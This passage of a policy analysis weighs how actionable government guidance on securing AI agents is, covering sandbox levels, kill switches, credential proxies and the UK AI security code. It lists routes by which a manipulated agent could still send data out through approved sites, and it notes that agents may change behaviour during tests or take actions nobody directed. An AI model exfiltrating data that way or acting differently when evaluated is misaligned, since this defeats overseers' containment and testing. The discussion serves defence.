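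The two pieces of advice can work together. A low-risk task may involve a tool that can do serious damage. For example, an agent that files documents may also be able to delete them. One practice is meant to stop agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones without a person's agreement. Controls on high-stakes actions would be a second barrier if that practice fails.

The limit to low-risk tasks, however, looks more like a starting point than a lasting rule. The agencies recommend "progressively increasing access and autonomy", and in their conclusion they refer to "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that organisations will move on to others. In a July 2026 statement, ASD (2026), the parent body of the centre that wrote the guide, didn't repeat the word "only" and advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and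 operational scope". A company that wants to go further can therefore find support for that in the same guide.

The agencies also do not define "low-risk". They recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no thresholds. For example, when an assistant sorts email, its actions are easy to reverse and a mistake usually does little harm. But the inbox may contain contracts, medical notes and password resets, so it is hard to call the task "non-sensitive". Depending on how strictly it is read, the rule either excludes most office assistants or permits almost anything that a person can undo.

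### Understanding and validating an agent

The agencies tell developers to use "interpretability tools" to show the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. They don't name any tools or say how much explanation is enough. The term could refer to software that displays the steps an agent wrote down, or to research methods that examine the numbers inside a model as it runs. A company that accesses its model over the internet normally can't see those numbers. It can read the written steps, but the model generated those too, and they may not show why the agent acted as it did.

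More logging doesn't solve this. The agencies ask for comprehensive records of prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and actions, but they also warn that such logs are huge, repetitive and hard to extract anything useful from. They recommend "storage-efficient" logging that keeps the critical information, but don't say which information is critical. In the procurement scenario, for example, an investigator would need the source of each payment instruction more than pages of the agent's reasoning.

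According to Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the UK NCSC's own advice is that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. A competent IT department can contain an agent and do much of the monitoring. Understanding its actions is harder, because the NCSC and its partners describe agents' decision-making in the joint guide as potentially opaque. Few agents would pass if understanding means explaining why the model chose an action, but many could if it means knowing what the agent can reach and what it did.

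The most serious gap in the guidance is in evaluation. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should get more access and autonomy. But they also write that weaknesses in existing evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Results may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also change their behaviour during a test.

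These passages give an organisation no sound basis for expanding an agent's role. A failed evaluation shows something the agent does wrong, but a pass is much weaker evidence. An organisation could sensibly withdraw access after a failed evaluation, and grant more after a pass only where permissions, isolation or the ability to undo an action would limit the damage if the evaluation was wrong. The agencies come close to this in their conclusion, where they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

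The agencies also suggest using agents to check other agents, either by validating tasks before execution or by comparing outputs. If two agents each make an error 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If both run on the same model and read the same false document, they could be wrong together nearly 5% of the time. The agencies warn that one agent's invented output can spread to others, but they don't say that the redundant agents should use different models. Their earlier advice on combining models against data poisoning has a similar omission.

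### The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026

The UK NCSC published more concrete advice on 20 August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The NCSC's previous advice was more general, telling organisations to "start small" and apply "existing cyber hygiene", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

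The August advice starts with how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner describes three arrangements in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*: a person may approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and step in when necessary, or let it work without review. The organisation should also write down what the agent is for and which "red lines" it must not cross.

The NCSC says that agents should always run in a sandbox and grades the sandbox's network access on four levels. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) sets out these levels. The last column below is an inference from them and not part of the NCSC's advice.

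| Level | What the agent can reach | How a manipulated agent could still send data out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | To any address |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Through an approved site that accepts messages or files |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | In prompts, which the model's provider receives |
| 4 | Nothing outside; the model runs inside the sandbox | No external network route |

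Heaton notes that even an agent with read-only access can leak data through the web addresses it visits, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration. He says that an approved list of addresses prevents this. Such a list would stop requests to unlisted addresses, but if it includes a file-sharing site where the attacker has an account, the agent can still leak data through that site. An approved list also makes little sense for a research assistant whose purpose is to browse the whole web.

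These levels are ordinary network security that a company could apply to any program. They are easier to check than the joint guide's advice to "apply isolation where possible", because a buyer can ask a supplier which level its product uses. Turner describes a similar scale for computing equipment, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

Other parts of the advice depend on how language models work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the surrounding software may compress earlier text, which could remove a rule such as "never contact customers". The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, a precaution that a conventional program doesn't need because its rules stay in its code. The NCSC adds that organisations should not rely on prompts alone, or on the safeguards built into a model.

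The NCSC also adapts credential handling. A proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and other services, can add the password or key to a request after the agent has sent it. The agent can then use the service without receiving the password or key, so hostile text can't make the agent reveal it. Hostile text could still make the agent misuse the service, so the NCSC also wants narrow permissions.

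The NCSC says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and that ending the agent's own process may not be enough. If the model runs elsewhere, cutting the connection to it prevents the agent, and any sub-agents that share the connection, from getting further instructions. Scripts that the agent has already started may keep running, so the NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict network access.

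One recommendation protects people outside the organisation. The NCSC encourages operators to make an agent's activity easy for third parties to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that lead back to the operator and adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Responsible operators of web crawlers have done this for years. It is more useful for agents because they may contact a third party's system for reasons their operator never anticipated, and the system's owner then needs to know whom to call.

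The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA discussed incidents during testing in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). They write that such incidents highlight the importance of traditional cyber security principles but also bring "novel considerations", which they attribute mainly to the systems' ability to act as agents and their advanced hacking skills.

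## What practitioners could act on and what stayed vague

A recommendation is actionable if a reader can learn from it who should do what, to which asset, and how to tell when the work is done. The last part matters because a manager has to be able to check a supplier's work to hold the supplier to the recommendation.

### Six recommendations

The table applies this definition to six recommendations from the 2023 guidelines and the April 2024 guide, two from each class of control. The judgements are this report's, not the agencies'.

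| Class | Recommendation | Clear who does what, to which asset? | Can anyone tell when it is done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Use phishing-resistant multifactor login (2024) | Yes | Yes, by trying to log in without the second factor |
| Ordinary | Hold AI suppliers to the standards set for other software (2023) | Yes, if the organisation has such standards | Yes for a supplier under contract |
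| Adapted | Publish hashes or signatures of model files once training ends (2023) | Yes | Yes, by computing the hash again |
| Adapted | Apply "appropriate" restrictions to actions that AI components trigger (2023) | Partly, because the restrictions are left open | No |
| AI-only | Test a model with adversarial inputs after modifying it (2024) | Yes | Only that somebody ran a test, not that it was good enough |
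| AI-only | Consider detecting adversarial inputs (2023) | Partly, because there is no method | No |

The advice on suppliers does not work for open-source software. Resilient Cyber points out that the volunteers who maintain open-source projects are not suppliers and have no legal obligation to meet anyone's demands. A company has to find out which open-source components it uses and check them itself.

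The word "appropriate" causes a different problem, because each developer can interpret it their own way. If a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds, one developer might cap them at £20, and another might allow any amount as long as the system logs it. Both could say they had followed the guidelines.

Other advice depends on tools that may not exist. In April 2024, NSA and its partners told operators to inspect imported models with AI-specific scanners "if and when available". A company that found no scanner could skip that step and still comply. Less than a year later, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommended scanning third-party models for hidden code. By then the 2024 advice had become easier to follow, though its wording was the same.

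In this sample, the most AI-specific advice is also the least actionable. Neither of the two AI-only recommendations passes completely, while one of the two in each of the other classes does. But six recommendations are too few to establish a general pattern, and they were not picked at random. Even if half of all AI-only recommendations were actionable, two picked at random would both fail a quarter of the time.

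How easy a control is to follow may depend less on its class than on the state of the research, which still offers no reliable way to detect adversarial inputs. If so, AI-only advice about keeping records should be easier to follow than AI-only advice about how a model behaves. The UK's code of practice could be used to check this.

### Comments from security professionals

Chris Hughes of Endor Labs told Dark Reading that the 2023 guidelines used the word "should" about 51 times. He expected the guidelines to have less effect than regulation, because security costs money and companies in a hurry "tend to not do what they're not required to do".

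That complaint is about the guidelines' force, which is separate from their clarity. A law requiring "appropriate" restrictions would be no clearer than the guidelines, and companies would have to argue with a regulator about what the word meant. Hughes also hoped that some suppliers would use the guidelines to stand out from competitors. That would work best for advice whose results customers can check.

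Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk, privacy and information security officer at AvePoint, responded more favourably to the April 2024 guide. She said in IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* that AI mostly "amplifies and accelerates" existing problems, and that good data governance can largely deal with any new ones. This view suits AvePoint, which sells data management software. She also said that organisations may not have given AI priority, and that the guide shows the foundations of a good security programme to be "nonnegotiable". Security officers can therefore use the guide to argue for a budget, even if it teaches them nothing new.

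There is little survey evidence on what developers did with this advice. In a Local Government Association survey, 81% of respondents named cyber security as the greatest AI risk, and a lack of standards was among the main barriers to adopting AI. These answers suggest that local government wants guidance, but they don't show whether it found the existing guidance usable.

### The UK consultation

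The best figures come from the UK government's consultation on its voluntary AI cyber security code. According to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, the government based the code on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines.

The UK government received 123 responses, mostly from organisations. It asked whether the draft gave developers and operators enough detail to improve security, and 107 respondents answered:

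| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 45% |
| No | 32% |
| Don't know | 23% |

The government described the 45% who answered yes as a majority, although that is less than half. The figure also overstates support for the level of detail. Nearly everyone who answered yes added a comment, and the most common theme, as among those who answered no, was a need for more detail or for guidance on implementation. The government doesn't say how many people raised this, and people who answer consultations may not be typical of developers.

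In the summary of its response, techUK (2024) reports that most contributing members saw no need for a new national code. Many of techUK's members would have to follow such a code, so they have an interest in limiting their obligations.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body with over 155,000 members, supported the principles but found much of their language unclear. It called "assets" too vague because anything can be an asset, and noted that "infrastructure" could include the railways. It couldn't tell whether "secure your supply chain" meant protecting the suppliers or protecting the organisation from them. It also expected many readers not to know what a "prompt" is.

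Some of the IET's proposed fixes wouldn't help much. It wanted to replace "assets" with "assets driven by AI", but training data and model weights, which the principle is meant to protect, aren't driven by AI. Its request for clear examples of a good outcome was more useful, because readers can use an example to judge when the work is done.

The IET also asked who would hold each role in an autonomous system. For a self-driving farm vehicle, the "end-user" might be the driver or the company that operates it. Until someone decides which, advice addressed to end-users doesn't meet the first part of the definition, even if the rest of it is precise.

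### Why the drafters stayed general

The government decided not to add more detailed provisions to the code because it "did not want to make it prescriptive". It removed fixed time periods from the requirements on staff training, and moved one training provision to a separate guide so that the code would stay relevant as technology changed. NIST, NSA and CISA give a similar reason in their October 2026 practices, saying they expect new technical solutions to keep changing implementation details.

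Broad advice also covers more kinds of system. For example, a rule that every organisation must publish hashes of its model files would make no sense for a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model. But the IET objected that the draft didn't distinguish advanced AI from basic AI, or critical applications from consumer apps.

The draft of the code's testing principle contained detailed, AI-specific provisions on red teaming. The government cut them back because some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The new text requires operators to test a system before deployment and says they should use independent testers with relevant skills. The requirement to test before deployment could apply unchanged to any software.

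However, the government made the advice on hashes firmer. The draft recommended that developers release hashes for model components they make available to others, and the final code says they "shall" do so. The code is voluntary, but anyone who wants to claim that they follow it has to meet this requirement. The government also added a provision on checking that a model's outputs don't let users reverse engineer the model or its training data, so not all of its changes removed AI-specific advice.

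### Principle 8, with examples

To supply the missing detail, the government commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos, and published it with the code in January 2025. Sotiropoulos applies each provision to four kinds of organisation. The table shows his examples for two provisions of Principle 8, "Document your data, models and prompts".

| Organisation | Hashes of model files | Sources of public training data |
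|---|---|---|
| Builds a chatbot on another company's model | Not applicable | Log the web address and time for all data the chatbot looks up |
| Trains and hosts a fraud detector | Give clients hashes of any models it shares with them | Record addresses and collection dates, plus supplier contacts for bought data |
| Sells access to its own large language model | Keep hashes of every version, and provide them if another company hosts the model | Also record which scraping software it used and any poisoning risks it found |
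| Releases its model for anyone to download | Publish hashes on model hubs, its own website and its code repository | Require an address and time with every contribution of data |

These examples are much easier to follow than the code's wording. The advice to publish a hash in several places is good because an attacker who took over a model hub page could replace both the model and the hash beside it. A careful user could compare that hash with the one on the developer's website.

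The provision on training data is an AI-only control, and it is fully actionable. Developers should record at least where they got public data and when. Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain and puts poisoned text on it:

1. The developer's software downloads a page from the domain and records the address and time.
2. Months later, a researcher reports that the attacker controlled the domain from 3 to 9 March.
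3. The developer searches the records for that domain and those dates.
4. If the only copy dates from 12 February, the developer can rule out this attack. If it dates from 5 March, the developer knows which page to remove and, if the records also show how the data was used, which models to examine.

The record can't show whether the poisoned page changed the model's behaviour, and it is useful only once somebody discovers the attack, which the code acknowledges may never happen. But an auditor can easily check whether the record exists. This supports the idea that AI-only advice isn't inherently vague, and that the hard part is telling developers how to make a model behave reliably.

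Under the code, developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but nobody knows how to guarantee this. For a chatbot, Sotiropoulos recommends threat modelling and controls such as input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks". Developers can act on that advice, but input validation cannot fully prevent prompt injection.

His most definite numbers are mostly for ordinary security controls. In one example, a company patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30. He suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" to stop customers copying a language model through its answers, but doesn't give a value for X.

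No single request limit X would suit every model. An attacker held to ten requests a minute would need about 17 hours to send the 10,001 queries needed to copy the road-sign model described earlier. Copying a large language model's abilities would take far more queries, and the attacker could spread them over many accounts. A worked example of how to choose the limit would have been more useful than a fixed number or the placeholder X.

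Sotiropoulos also leaves out how to verify that an organisation has met each provision, because standards bodies have their own process for writing such checks. This hardly matters for hashes, which anyone with the file can check. But the code also requires "proportionate" protection of confidential model weights, and without a way to verify this, the organisation must decide for itself whether it has done enough.

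### The 2026 documents and the victims of agents

The May 2026 agent guide limits agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but the agencies don't explain which tasks qualify. *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, repeats this vague limit without explaining it either.

The October 2026 practices are more specific. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. NIST, NSA and CISA advise routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which an engineer can build and an auditor can inspect. They also tell organisations to set up severity scores for incidents, but list such scores among the areas that need future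 work. Until the agencies publish a scale, two laboratories could rate the same incident very differently.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed", in the words of its summary. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But both are instructions to the organisation whose agent caused the trouble. The practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, not for a company that finds somebody else's agent in its network.

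Such a company may not know whether the practices apply. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, so damage caused by a prompt injection doesn't count. The victim would see the same deleted files either way, and the evidence of what prompted the agent would probably be in the operator's logs.

The victim also has to find the operator before it can use the reporting channel. The UK NCSC's August advice on making agents traceable would help if the operator had followed it before the incident.
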